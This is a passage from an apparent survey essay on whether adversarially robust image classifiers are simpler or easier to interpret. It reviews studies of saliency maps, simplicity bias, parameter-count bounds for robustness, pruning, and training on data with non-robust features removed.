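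Ordinary training does little to prevent the tilted boundary. Adversarial training with a limit of 0.5 rules it out, because an attacker could easily push points across it. The gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so without the tilt it points towards the other class, along a direction in which real data vary. Kim and colleagues conjectured that this happens in image classifiers, and saw the tilt disappear when they trained small networks on two clouds of points.

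They tested a consequence of this conjecture on three sets of small images. For each set, they trained a second network to compress a picture into a short code and redraw it. The redrawn version estimates the nearest plausible picture, so its distance from the original indicates how far the original lies from the manifold. Pictures altered to fool robust networks lay closer to the manifold than pictures altered to fool ordinary ones, and training against stronger attacks brought them closer still. This fits the conjecture but does not show that tilted boundaries are the cause.

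Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, made the idea exact. Add a little random noise $u$ to an input, and let $u_{\text{off}}$ be the part of the noise that leads away from the manifold. For small noise, the output changes by about $\nabla f(x)\cdot u$, and the average square of that change is proportional to $\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$. The same holds for the off-manifold part, so as the noise shrinks,

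$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\ \longrightarrow\ \frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

The left side measures how much of the model's sensitivity to noise comes from implausible changes. The right side is the share of the gradient that points off the manifold. In the example above, that share is zero for the upright boundary and $100/101$, or 99%, for the tilted one. A model's gradients therefore follow real images exactly when the model is comparatively insensitive to implausible changes.

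This is close to a restatement, and it doesn't explain why robust training should produce such models. Robust training penalises sensitivity equally in every direction. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell cats from dogs, so reducing it there raises the ordinary loss. Reducing it off the manifold doesn't, so they expect robust training to remove off-manifold sensitivity first. They say they have not proved this.

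Their experiments agree with it. They trained many copies of a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using several methods and many strengths of robust training. As the strength increased, sensitivity off the manifold fell while sensitivity along it stayed about the same. Past a certain point, both fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked most like an independent estimate of what makes a picture typical of its class when the training was of intermediate strength. So greater robustness makes the gradients clearer only up to a point. The researchers measured the likeness with a formula that tracks human judgements of similarity, rather than by asking people.

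The same work offers a reason why a clear gradient might show the parts of a picture that matter. The best possible classifier's output does not depend on parts that carry no information about the label, so its gradient is zero there. To test whether robust networks behave similarly, Srinivas and colleagues added a letter "A" to pictures of handwritten digits. Both the ordinary and the robust network tolerated noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, but the difference was much larger for the robust one. In a task where every part of the picture helps to predict the label, though, even the best classifier's gradient would be spread across the whole picture.

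### Distance from the boundary

Christian Etmann and colleagues proposed a different cause in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. They defined the alignment of a picture $x$ with its saliency map $g$ as

$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|\langle x,g\rangle|}{\|g\|}$$

The alignment is large when bright parts of the saliency map coincide with bright parts of the picture. For a linear classifier that uses the sign of $\langle x,z\rangle$, the map is the list of weights $z$, and the alignment equals the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, $|\langle x,z\rangle|/\|z\|$. For example, if a picture has two pixels, of brightness 3 and 4, then with weights $(1,0)$ the alignment and the distance are both 3. With weights $(3,4)$, the map is identical to the picture, and both are 5, the largest value possible.

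For networks, the identity becomes an upper bound on an estimate of the distance, with extra terms that grow as the network departs from this simple form. Etmann and colleagues trained networks with increasing penalties on the size of the gradient. Median alignment rose with median robustness on ImageNet and, up to a point, on handwritten digits. Within a single network, digits further from the boundary had better-aligned maps, but on ImageNet there was no visible relation between alignment and robustness from one picture to the next. The researchers attributed this to the complexity of ImageNet, which forces an accurate network to be far from linear.

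This only partly explains why robust networks' maps resemble the pictures, since it works best for the models that least need explaining. The penalty could also have produced both effects by making the networks smoother, which is the third factor that Casper worries about. Alignment is also a doubtful measure of comprehensibility, because a map that just copied the picture would score highest while revealing nothing about the decision. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating the two. They also propose a penalty to train for alignment directly, but note that it would shrink gradients too, so any gain in robustness would need careful interpretation.

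### Cleaning up learned features

The explanations so far concern gradients with respect to pixels, but Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, examine the weights inside the network. In their theory, each picture combines a few patterns from a large dictionary. Ordinary training gives each neuron a useful pattern plus a faint "dense mixture" of nearly all the others.

Even a faint mixture matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are 10,000 patterns, and each picture contains 25 of them at a strength of 0.2, which gives it a length of 1. A neuron has a weight of 1 on its main pattern and 0.002, positive or negative, on every other. On an ordinary picture, the 25 small contributions mostly cancel and typically total about 0.002. An attacker who changes the picture by a length of only 0.1 can spread the change over all 10,000 patterns with signs that match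 the weights. Nothing cancels, so the total is $0.1\times0.002\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.02$, ten times as much. The effect on one neuron is still small, but the mixtures in different neurons point in similar directions, so the effects add up.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved for one family of such tasks that a network with a single hidden layer learns these mixtures in ordinary training, however much data it has. The trained network is almost perfectly accurate on clean inputs but has almost no accuracy under small attacks. Adversarial training removes the mixtures and makes the network robust by adjusting a small part of each feature, without discarding old features or learning new ones.

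Measurements on deeper networks are consistent with this. The researchers trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 normally, then continued with adversarial training. Accuracy under attack rose from zero to more than 42%, while clean accuracy fell from above 80% to above 65%. Yet most neurons' weights kept a correlation of at least about 0.8 with their values before adversarial training. Images of the features became visibly cleaner.

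This explanation ties robustness to a simpler internal code more closely than the others do, because a single change produces both. It also fits badly with a strictly one-way view, because if dense mixtures cause the weakness, removing them by some means other than adversarial training ought to help too. But the theory does not support using a simpler form of model to gain robustness. For the same tasks, Allen-Zhu and Li proved that linear classifiers and other low-complexity models cannot withstand the attacks, however they are trained. A neuron with a threshold can output zero until its input is large enough, and so ignore a small change, whereas a linear model passes every change on. Dropping weak features, which worked for the handwritten fives and sevens, does not help here because every pattern counts about equally towards the label.

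### Why the maps are sparse

The saliency maps of robust networks are often sparse, meaning that a few pixels have large values and most have values near zero. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (October 2026), Lunk, Garreau and colleagues traced this sparsity to the way researchers usually limit the attacker.

The usual limit lets the attacker change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$. To a first approximation, that can raise a model's output by

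$$\varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

which is the same sum that appeared in the calculation for fives and sevens. Compare a gradient with a slope of 1 on one pixel and a gradient with a slope of 0.1 on each of a hundred pixels. Both have a straight-line length of 1, but the sums are 1 and 10, so the spread-out gradient lets the attacker do ten times as much damage. If the limit were on the straight-line size of the whole change, the damage would be equal. Training against the usual attack therefore favours gradients that concentrate on few pixels.

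Lunk and colleagues' theorem makes this precise for networks with one hidden layer that choose between two classes. They consider what happens as the number of training examples and neurons grows, while the attack limit and a penalty on large weights shrink to zero at coordinated rates. Among all the classifiers with the lowest achievable loss, training then selects one that minimises

$$\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,d\mu(x)+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

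The first term is the sum above, averaged over the data. The second measures how large the weights must be for a network to compute $f$. The coefficient $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of the weight penalty to the attack limit. Penalties on sums of absolute values are known to produce sparse solutions.

The theorem covers a variant of adversarial training that is the same as the standard method only for certain loss functions. It also assumes that data can occur anywhere in the region under study, whereas Kim and colleagues' account depends on real images occupying a thin slice of it. The theorem therefore explains only why the maps are sparse, not why their few bright pixels fall on the dog.

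The tests support the theory well. For ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with five random starts per setting, and for ready-made ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, stronger training attacks went with smaller sums and sparser maps. Sparsity increased even at attack limits too small to reduce clean accuracy much. The result isn't just an effect of smaller gradients, because one of the measures, the Hoyer index, does not change when all the gradients shrink by the same factor. The index did not rise when the researchers trained against attacks limited by straight-line distance, as the theory predicts, or when they merely increased the penalty on weights.

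Engstrom and colleagues, though, limited the attacker's changes by straight-line distance and still obtained recognisable features, so sparsity does not explain why robust networks' features are recognisable. A count of bright pixels may reflect how the attacker's changes were limited rather than anything about the network's reasoning.

### Whether the explanations are better

A map can look convincing and still misdescribe the network. Kim and colleagues cite two older methods, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation, that produce sharp maps by partly reconstructing the input, regardless of what the network's decision depends on. They therefore tested the maps of robust networks by replacing the pixels a map ranked as most important with a constant value, training a new network on the altered pictures, and measuring how far accuracy fell. If a map is good, accuracy should fall a lot. They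 also repeated the test with the pixels ranked as least important.

Stronger adversarial training generally gave better maps by both measures, with one exception among the tested combinations of attack and map. This is better evidence than how the maps look, but it is still indirect, because the score comes from a new network rather than the one whose map is being tested. The networks with clearer maps were also less accurate on clean pictures.

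Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) ran a much wider comparison in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, with 12 ImageNet networks and nine methods of drawing maps. Ten of the networks were ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five designs, and the other two were trained on a mixture of clean and attacked pictures. They checked whether a map's brightest pixel fell inside a box that people had drawn around the main object, and how well the whole bright area matched the box.

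Robust networks did better on both tests for the three methods based on gradients with respect to pixels. There was no significant difference for the other two families of methods. One of these, which includes GradCAM, combines the activity of the network's last convolutional layer, and the other hides parts of the picture and measures how the output changes. The advantage of robust networks has limited practical value, because GradCAM matched the box in 62% of cases on average across ordinary and robust networks, compared with 47% for the plain gradient. Anyone who wants a map that picks out the object can use a better method on an ordinary network and avoid the loss of accuracy from adversarial training, which cut ResNet-50's accuracy on clean pictures from 76% to 56%.

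Two other common tests gave opposite results. One removes pixels in order of importance and tracks how fast the network's confidence drops. Robust networks scored better on it under every family of methods. The other adds pixels to a blank picture and tracks how fast confidence rises, and ordinary networks scored better on it just as consistently. Nourelahi and colleagues found that both scores mostly reflected how confident a network was to begin with. The robust ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 0.56 in its chosen label, against 0.89 for the ordinary one. Studies that compare robust and ordinary networks on these scores may therefore have measured confidence instead of explanation quality.

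The two networks trained on mixed pictures were more accurate under attack than the adversarially trained ResNet-50, at 69% and 74% against 36%, but their maps located objects less well. If those figures are right, a more robust network can have less clear maps, contrary to expectation. The attack took only seven steps, however, and scores this high should be checked for gradient masking before anyone relies on them.

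Nearly all of this evidence concerns images. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that in other kinds of data, robust features may not match patterns that people perceive, and that adversarial training can make explanations less faithful. In a small experiment, *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?* (Senthilkumar, 2024) compared images with tabular data using counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change to get a different answer. The experiment measured how close the changed inputs came to real examples of the new class. For handwritten digits, robust networks gave more realistic counterfactuals, and training against stronger attacks improved them further. For a table of Californian housing data, the improvement appeared only near the decision boundary. Senthilkumar suggests that robust training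 on the table moved the network's most typical examples of a class away from the real data.

Results from education are more favourable to this view. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), a thesis, reports that robustly trained models gave more consistent explanations that relied on fewer features. The thesis also includes interviews with 20 learning scientists about how much inconsistency they would accept before they stopped trusting a system. Consistency matters to such users, but a consistent explanation can still be wrong.

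### Whether people understand robust networks better

Very few experiments have tested with human participants whether more robust models are easier to understand. The most informative is *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), which studied nine networks. Only one, a ResNet-50, was adversarially trained, but the nine also included an ordinary ResNet-50, so the two can be compared with the design held fixed.

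The researchers picked 84 units at random from each network, where a unit is a single channel that responds to some pattern in the picture. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The example images were real photographs in one version of the task and computer-generated images, made to excite or suppress the unit, in the other. At least 63 people per network passed the attention checks in each version, and 30 different people judged each unit.

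With computer-drawn examples, people did significantly better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one, and better than on every other network tested except GoogLeNet, a much older design. This confirms in tests with people what Engstrom and colleagues had judged by eye. But real photographs were far more helpful than drawings for every network, including the robust one. People scored about 80% with photographs, and most of the differences between networks were not significant. Robust training made the drawings more helpful but did not make the network more predictable from photographs.

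Even the 80% came from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs were among those that activated the unit most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme photographs for two of the non-robust networks, performance dropped sharply, and with computer-drawn examples it fell close to chance. They did not run this harder test on the robust network, so its advantage might not hold there. Someone who can predict how one unit responds also can't necessarily predict what the whole network will answer.

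Recent studies with people have only partly filled the gap. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision saw saliency maps from an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with extra smoothing. They rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification, then picked the most comprehensible of the three. These ratings measure how satisfied people feel, so they can't show whether anyone could predict or correct the network. Another reason for caution is that, in the same study, adversarial training made maps sparser and steadier when the input changed but could make them less stable relative to the network's output.

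*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) used a more demanding test. Its 377 participants had to predict where in a new picture a feature would respond, or describe what the feature represented. The two tasks ranked the networks very similarly, and neither ranking matched the networks' performance on other benchmarks. The experiment compared two networks trained on labelled pictures with four large general-purpose ones. It did not compare robust networks with ordinary ones, though the same tasks would suit that comparison well.

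People might also predict how a robust network will classify a picture without any explanation, by assuming that it will classify it as they would. Reznik and colleagues' results give some idea of how well this would work. Their 60 participants also reported how confident they were. When the researchers took account of this and the strength of each network's prediction, they found a weak positive relation between people and two of the four networks they studied most closely, the convolutional ones. On pictures designed to make other classifiers disagree, all four networks matched people's answers more often than chance, but the majority opinion of other participants matched them better. On such pictures, people who used their own judgment to predict a robust classifier would therefore do better than guessing, but not as well as when predicting other people.

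## The view that simplicity and robustness conflict

Other researchers expect simplification to make models easier to fool. Their case is strongest when the simpler model leaves out reliable detail. Suppose each of a hundred features exactly equals the label, which is +1 or −1. One rule uses only a single feature, while another adds up all hundred and takes the sign of the total. Both rules are always right on unaltered data.

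An attacker defeats the one-feature rule by moving its feature from 1 to 0, a change of straight-line length 1. The smallest change that brings the longer rule's total from 100 to 0 subtracts 1 from every feature and has length $\sqrt{100}=10$. By this measure, the longer rule withstands a change ten times as large. But if the attacker may shift every feature by the same amount, both rules fail at a shift of 1.

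| Limit on the attacker | One feature | Sum of a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line length of the whole change | Fails at 1 | Fails at 10 |
| Shift applied to every feature | Fails at 1 | Fails at 1 |
| Number of features reversed completely | Fails at 1 | Fails at 50 |

The effect of simplification therefore depends on which attacks are allowed and which features are dropped. In the earlier example of one strong feature and a hundred weak ones, keeping the weak features hurt the model under a large shift. Here the dropped features are as good as the one kept, so dropping them never helps.

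### Networks that settle on one feature

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets to test whether a large network uses all the reliable evidence it has. In one dataset, each input had 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. For one number, a single threshold separated the two classes. Each of the other 49 arranged the classes in five alternating bands, so a rule based on it needed four thresholds.

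The researchers trained several kinds of network and then shuffled parts of the data to see which features the networks used. Shuffling the one-threshold feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the others changed nothing, even for a network with 2,000 hidden units and 249 banded features available. Similarly, when pictures joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

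A classifier that averaged a correct rule for each of $d$ features would withstand changes whose length is proportional to $\sqrt d$, as in the hundred-feature example, but the trained networks failed at a length that does not grow with $d$. Shah and colleagues found single changes that each fooled a network on many inputs, and more than 99% of each change fell on the simplest feature. Adversarial training helped a little when there were several simple features to combine, but the networks still ignored the complex ones. In another dataset, networks preferred a simple feature that was right 95% of the time to banded features that were always right.

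This is good evidence that a preference for simple features can make a network fragile, since the researchers controlled what every feature could predict. They also proved a version of it for networks with one hidden layer. It is less certain how often this happens with real data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such studies used partly artificial data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature, and they supply one only for networks with one hidden layer. The advantage of using all the features also applies to attacks that limit the straight-line length of the change to the input, and would probably shrink or vanish if the attacker could shift every number at once.

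### Tasks that need a complex robust rule

Shah and colleagues' networks could have represented a robust rule but did not learn one. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed two tasks that each have a simple accurate rule and a complex robust rule, but no rule that is both simple and robust.

In one task, every feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 51% of the time. The simple rules are weighted sums. With 10,000 features, the sign of the plain sum is right about 98% of the time, but an attacker who can shift each feature by a half defeats it every time, much as with the average of a hundred weak features. A rule that reads one feature keeps its accuracy under this attack, but that accuracy is 51%. Nakkiran proved that every weighted sum has this kind of trouble. For sums that give each feature a weight of 0 or 1, there is a constant $\gamma$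 such that

$$(\text{error under attack})+(\text{ordinary error})^{\gamma}\ \ge\ 1$$

so error under attack approaches 100% as ordinary error approaches zero.

Rounding every feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding them up defeats the attack. A feature shifted by a half still rounds to its original value, so the rule is right 98% of the time with or without the attack. The rounding undoes every permitted change, so this isn't gradient masking. Nakkiran counts the rounding rule as more complex because it is no longer a weighted sum, but it is barely harder to follow, and it works by discarding detail from the input.

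He recognised that this example might be unsatisfying and built a harder one. Each input is a string of $n$ random bits $z$, preceded by one extra number:

$$x=\big(\varepsilon\,g(z),\ z\big),\qquad y=g(z)$$

The function $g$ gives 0 or 1 and is extremely hard to compute. On untouched data, a classifier can read the answer from the extra number and ignore the bits. An attacker who can shift each number by $\varepsilon$ can erase that information, so the classifier has to compute $g$ from the bits. If $g$ is a random function, this essentially means looking the answer up in a table, which has about a quadrillion entries for 50 bits.

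This proves that robustness can require exponentially more complexity. It doesn't show that recognising dogs is such a task, and Nakkiran calls a distribution this hard "unlikely to appear in Nature". He suggests a more realistic version in which $g$ is too hard only for networks of some particular size. That version is plausible, because a faint texture could correspond to the extra number and the animal's shape to the bits. Experiments would be needed to tell whether it is true of a given task.

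### How many parameters smoothness requires

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a result for a much broader range of tasks. It concerns a model's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of a change in the output to the straight-line length of the change in the input that causes it. If this constant is small, small changes to the input can't change the output much.

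Take $n$ training examples with $d$ numbers each, and a model with $p$ adjustable numbers, or parameters. Let $\sigma^2$ be the average squared error that remains even for the best possible predictor because the labels are noisy. If the model's training error is below this level by some margin $\eta$, then, leaving out logarithmic factors,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

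The proof first estimates the probability that a single function with Lipschitz constant $L$ matches $n$ random labels. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, a property called isoperimetry. The chance of matching all the labels is therefore only about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to match only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. Rearranging this gives the bound that $L$ must be at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

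MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels. A model that fits them with 60,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant at least about $\sqrt{784}=28$ times the lower limit for a model with $nd = 60{,}000 \times 784$, or about 47 million, parameters. The pixels of a digit do not vary independently, so Bubeck and Sellke suggest using an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which lowers the number of parameters needed to between 1 and 10 million. They compare this with earlier experiments in which accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at some 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, they estimated that a robust model would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks then trained for robustness on it had 0.1 to 1 billion. They call these comparisons highly speculative, and the MNIST results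 fit the prediction only loosely.

The theorem is sound, but the need for $d$ times as many parameters comes from its assumption of isoperimetry, which real images may or may not satisfy. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) reports that the best comparable bound for arbitrary data of limited size is of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, without the factor $d$. Peter keeps the factor $d$ under a weaker assumption about the data, but only if the parameter count, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61 times the number of examples. Above that limit, the guarantee weakens.

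The bound also applies only to models that fit the noise in their labels. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training early, once the error reaches the noise level, could avoid the bound, but training a large network and then teaching a small one to imitate it could not, unless the large network was exponentially large. Large models are not always robust, either. Peter cites work on random features models, which remain fragile however many parameters they have.

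Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, leave out the noise and ask how large a network must be to memorise any dataset while giving the same answer throughout a ball around each example. Let $\rho$ be the radius of the ball as a fraction of half the smallest distance between examples with different labels. For the hardest datasets, the first layer needs at least $\rho^2\min\{N-1,d\}$ neurons, where $N$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the number of values in each. With 60,000 examples of 784 values, that means at least 8 neurons for $\rho=0.1$ and 196 for $\rho=0.5$. Robustness adds essentially nothing to the parameter count when $\rho$ is small enough, but for a dataset of this size the proof covers only values below about one ten-millionth. It is still unknown how many parameters robustness adds for somewhat larger values.

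### Robust learning can require more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows that learning a robust classifier can require more training examples than learning an accurate one. In the paper's main example, the inputs of two classes scatter around two opposite points in $d$ dimensions. With suitable noise, a single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier that is 99% accurate. To learn one that withstands a shift of $\varepsilon$ in every coordinate, the number of examples must grow roughly as $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$, whatever the learning method.

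Suppose, for example, that there are 10,000 coordinates, the classes are centred on +1 and −1 in each, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4. A classifier can use the one labelled example as its weights. Most of each weight is noise, but the noise largely cancels when summed over all the coordinates. The score averages 10,000 in favour of the correct label with a standard deviation of about 1,650, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

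An attacker who shifts every coordinate by 0.5 lowers the score by half the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is about 32,900, because noise makes the weights large whatever their sign, so the attack lowers the score by about 16,450 and the classifier is almost always wrong. If the weights are the average of 16 examples, the noise in each weight falls to a quarter and the sum falls to about 11,700. The same attack then removes only about 5,800 of the 10,000, and the classifier is almost never wrong, with or without the attack.

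Both classifiers are weighted sums of 10,000 numbers, so robustness required more data but no more complexity. This result gives little support to the view that a robust model must be more complex, although people sometimes cite it as evidence. Schmidt and colleagues' second example does involve complexity, and its features are +1 and −1, much like Nakkiran's. Weighted sums again need many examples to become robust, but a rule that thresholds each feature needs no more data than ordinary learning. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, and adding a thresholding step to a network greatly reduced the data needed for robustness on MNIST too.

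This shortcut doesn't work for photographs. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified about 87% of new images without an attack. Under attack, it correctly classified nearly all its training images but only 47% of new ones. Too little training data would be expected to produce this gap, but the gap doesn't prove that the data were insufficient.

### Whether feature compression causes fragility

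In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) make the broadest claim for a conflict. They argue that a network is fragile because it bases its decision on a small part of the difference between two classes, so an attacker needs to change only that part.

A small example shows how a simpler rule can be less robust. Two hidden switches, each set to +1 or −1, determine an input with two coordinates. The input is the first switch's setting times $(5,0)$ plus the second's times $(3,1)$, and the label is the second switch's setting. This gives the inputs $(8,1)$ and $(-2,1)$ for the label +1, and $(2,-1)$ and $(-8,-1)$ for −1. Reading the sign of the second coordinate always gives the right label, but a change of length 1 defeats this rule. A rule that returns the label of the nearest of these four inputs withstands changes of up to $\sqrt5\approx2.2$.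 The one-coordinate rule is weaker because the second switch also moves the input by 3 along the first coordinate, which the rule doesn't use.

Gao and colleagues' theorem extends this to $d$ switches with random effects, which produce $2^d$ inputs. With high probability, inputs with different labels are at least a constant times $\sqrt d$ apart, so the nearest-input rule tolerates changes whose size grows with $\sqrt d$. A linear network that recovers the label switch exactly must ignore the other $d-1$ switches, and a change of constant size is enough to cause an error. Its robustness is therefore only about $1/\sqrt d$ of the best possible. Another theorem covers nonlinear networks, but only for small steps around a given point.

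The predictions worked well on data of this kind. In 18 trained networks with $d=12$, the theory predicted that an attacker would need on average 33% of the change required to defeat the best classifier, and the measured figure was 36%. The evidence from real images is more limited, since the researchers tested only five handwritten sevens and four photographs of English springers. Making the network classify a springer as an Afghan hound took 6% to 8% of half the distance from the springer to the nearest hound photograph, while the theory predicted 3% to 8%. This halfway distance is also a doubtful estimate of what the best classifier could withstand, since that classifier might not change its answer halfway between the two photographs.

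"Root cause" is too strong for this evidence, and a short version of the work has the more cautious title *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*. Compression here means that the network's gradient points away from the direct route between two classes. If the gradient has a similar size everywhere, poor alignment almost automatically implies a short route for the attacker. This describes the geometry of a fragile network but doesn't explain why the network learned it.

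This compression also differs from simplification. In the earlier example of a tilted boundary, the classifier that used $x_1+10x_2$ was fragile for the reason Gao and colleagues give, and the simpler classifier, which used $x_1$ alone, was robust. A network can also compress in their sense while giving weight to every pixel. The theory does give a good reason not to delete features just because an attacker can exploit them. Gao and colleagues argue that a so-called non-robust feature may be part of a robust one, as the second coordinate was in the switches example, and that a robust model may need it.

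### Pruned and compressed models under attack

Engineers often simplify networks to save memory, which allows more direct tests of whether simplicity and robustness conflict. Pruning removes weights or whole neurons, and low-rank approximation restricts a layer to a few directions of activity. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) explains how networks suited to such compression could become fragile.

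A layer stretches its input by different factors in different directions. Suppose one layer stretches a hundred directions by a factor of 1 each. Its overall size, the square root of the sum of the squared factors, is 10. A second layer of the same overall size that uses only one direction stretches it by a factor of 10. The second layer is very easy to compress, but an attacker who finds that direction gets ten times the effect that the same change to the input would have on the first layer.

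Barsbey and colleagues tested this by training networks to be increasingly compressible while holding the overall size of the weights fixed. As compressibility rose, accuracy under attack fell, even relative to accuracy on clean data, so the networks weren't just getting worse in general. The same pattern appeared in convolutional networks and transformers, where they controlled the size of the weights less strictly, and it persisted under adversarial training. When they pruned adversarially trained networks, no pruned version did better than the ordinary unpruned one. But the networks trained to be compressible kept far more of their accuracy under heavy pruning, so they might still be better for devices with little memory.

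This is the best experimental evidence for a conflict, because the researchers changed compressibility directly and ruled out one obvious alternative cause. It applies to structured compression, which concentrates a network's activity in a few neurons or directions. Removing individual weights throughout a network need not have that effect, and in some studies it improved robustness. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) removed the 80% of a network's weights that responded most to differences between kinds of picture. The pruned networks did better than the full ones at nearly every strength of two standard gradient attacks. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025) tested a method that prunes while preventing a few directions from dominating. Accuracy under one attack rose from 68.7% with no pruning to 72.8% with 90% of the weights removed. Other pruning methods lost accuracy in the same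 comparison, which fits Barsbey and colleagues' explanation well.

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) found that classifiers became more robust when the features they received were simplified, so that each feature combined only a few of the input numbers instead of all. For linear classifiers, the gain has an exact guarantee, so weak attacks can't explain it. The result also agrees with the earlier calculation for handwritten fives and sevens.

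Results for language models are mixed as well. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports that pruning made a model more resistant to prompts designed to bypass its safety training. The pruning targeted unsafe behaviour, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of making a model smaller in general. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) tested how quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits, affects models that write computer code. The quantised versions were often more robust than the originals, especially among small models, but some larger models became less robust.

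These studies used different attacks, networks and ways of choosing what to remove, so we can't tell from their results which kind of pruning is best. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, found that even methods designed to preserve robustness were hard to compare fairly, and built a common benchmark for them. Barsbey and colleagues interpret the results of such benchmarks as showing that these methods are only marginally better than removing the smallest weights.

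### Whether a larger model is harder to understand

Even if robust models need many parameters, people might still be able to understand them, because a parameter count is a bad measure of how hard a model is to follow. One example is a smooth model with $n(d+1)$ parameters, which Bubeck and Sellke construct to show that their bound is nearly the best possible. It stores every training example and answers according to whether the new input is close to one of them. For MNIST, it would have about 47 million parameters, yet a person could understand any of its decisions by looking at the stored digit responsible. It would classify photographs poorly, though, since two pictures of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel.

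*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that three neural networks trained on an artificial two-class task had decision boundaries that were too simple to be robust. A rule that copied the label of the nearest training example was much more robust. Its boundary was more intricate than the networks', but the rule takes one sentence to state. In an experiment by Popowski and colleagues, people could predict the behavior of some ranking algorithms built on large language models, so size was also a poor guide to predictability.

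A large model can also use few features. The network with 2,000 hidden units in Shah and colleagues' experiment used only one of 250 features, which made it easy to predict and to fool. The adversarially trained networks that Lunk and colleagues studied had as many parameters as ordinary ones, but their outputs were sensitive to fewer pixels. Although adversarial training leads some networks to use more features, the theorems about parameter counts do not imply that it must.

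Engineers can also simplify the question a model has to answer. *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) trained classifiers to sort images into different numbers of classes, then tested them on the same two-class task. With ordinary training, using more classes slightly improved accuracy on that task, but with robust training it clearly reduced accuracy under attack.

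## Does removing information from the data make a model more robust?

Besides pruning detail from networks, researchers have tried removing it from the data, which is the most literal way to test whether simplification makes a model more robust. Some removed non-robust features from the whole training set, and others simplified each picture just before a network classified it. Another approach leaves the pictures unchanged and limits how much information the network keeps about them.

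### Removing non-robust features from the training set

Unlike the handwritten fives and sevens, photographs have no short list of reliable pixels, so *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) used a robust network to choose which information to keep.

They first adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they picked another at random and adjusted its pixels until the robust network represented the two almost identically, as Engstrom and colleagues did with the dog and the bird. They then gave the adjusted picture the training picture's label. If the training picture shows a frog and the random one shows a truck, the truck comes to look like a frog. Faint patterns left over from the truck don't help a learner predict the label, because the researchers chose the truck at random.

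Finally, they trained a new network on the adjusted pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on ordinary pictures. These tests limited the total size of the attacker's change to a picture, measured as straight-line (Euclidean) distance.

| Training method and data | No attack | Length 0.25 | Length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95% | 4% | 0% |
| Ordinary, pictures adjusted with a robust network | 85% | 48% | 22% |
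| Ordinary, pictures adjusted with an ordinary network | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 91% | 82% | 71% |

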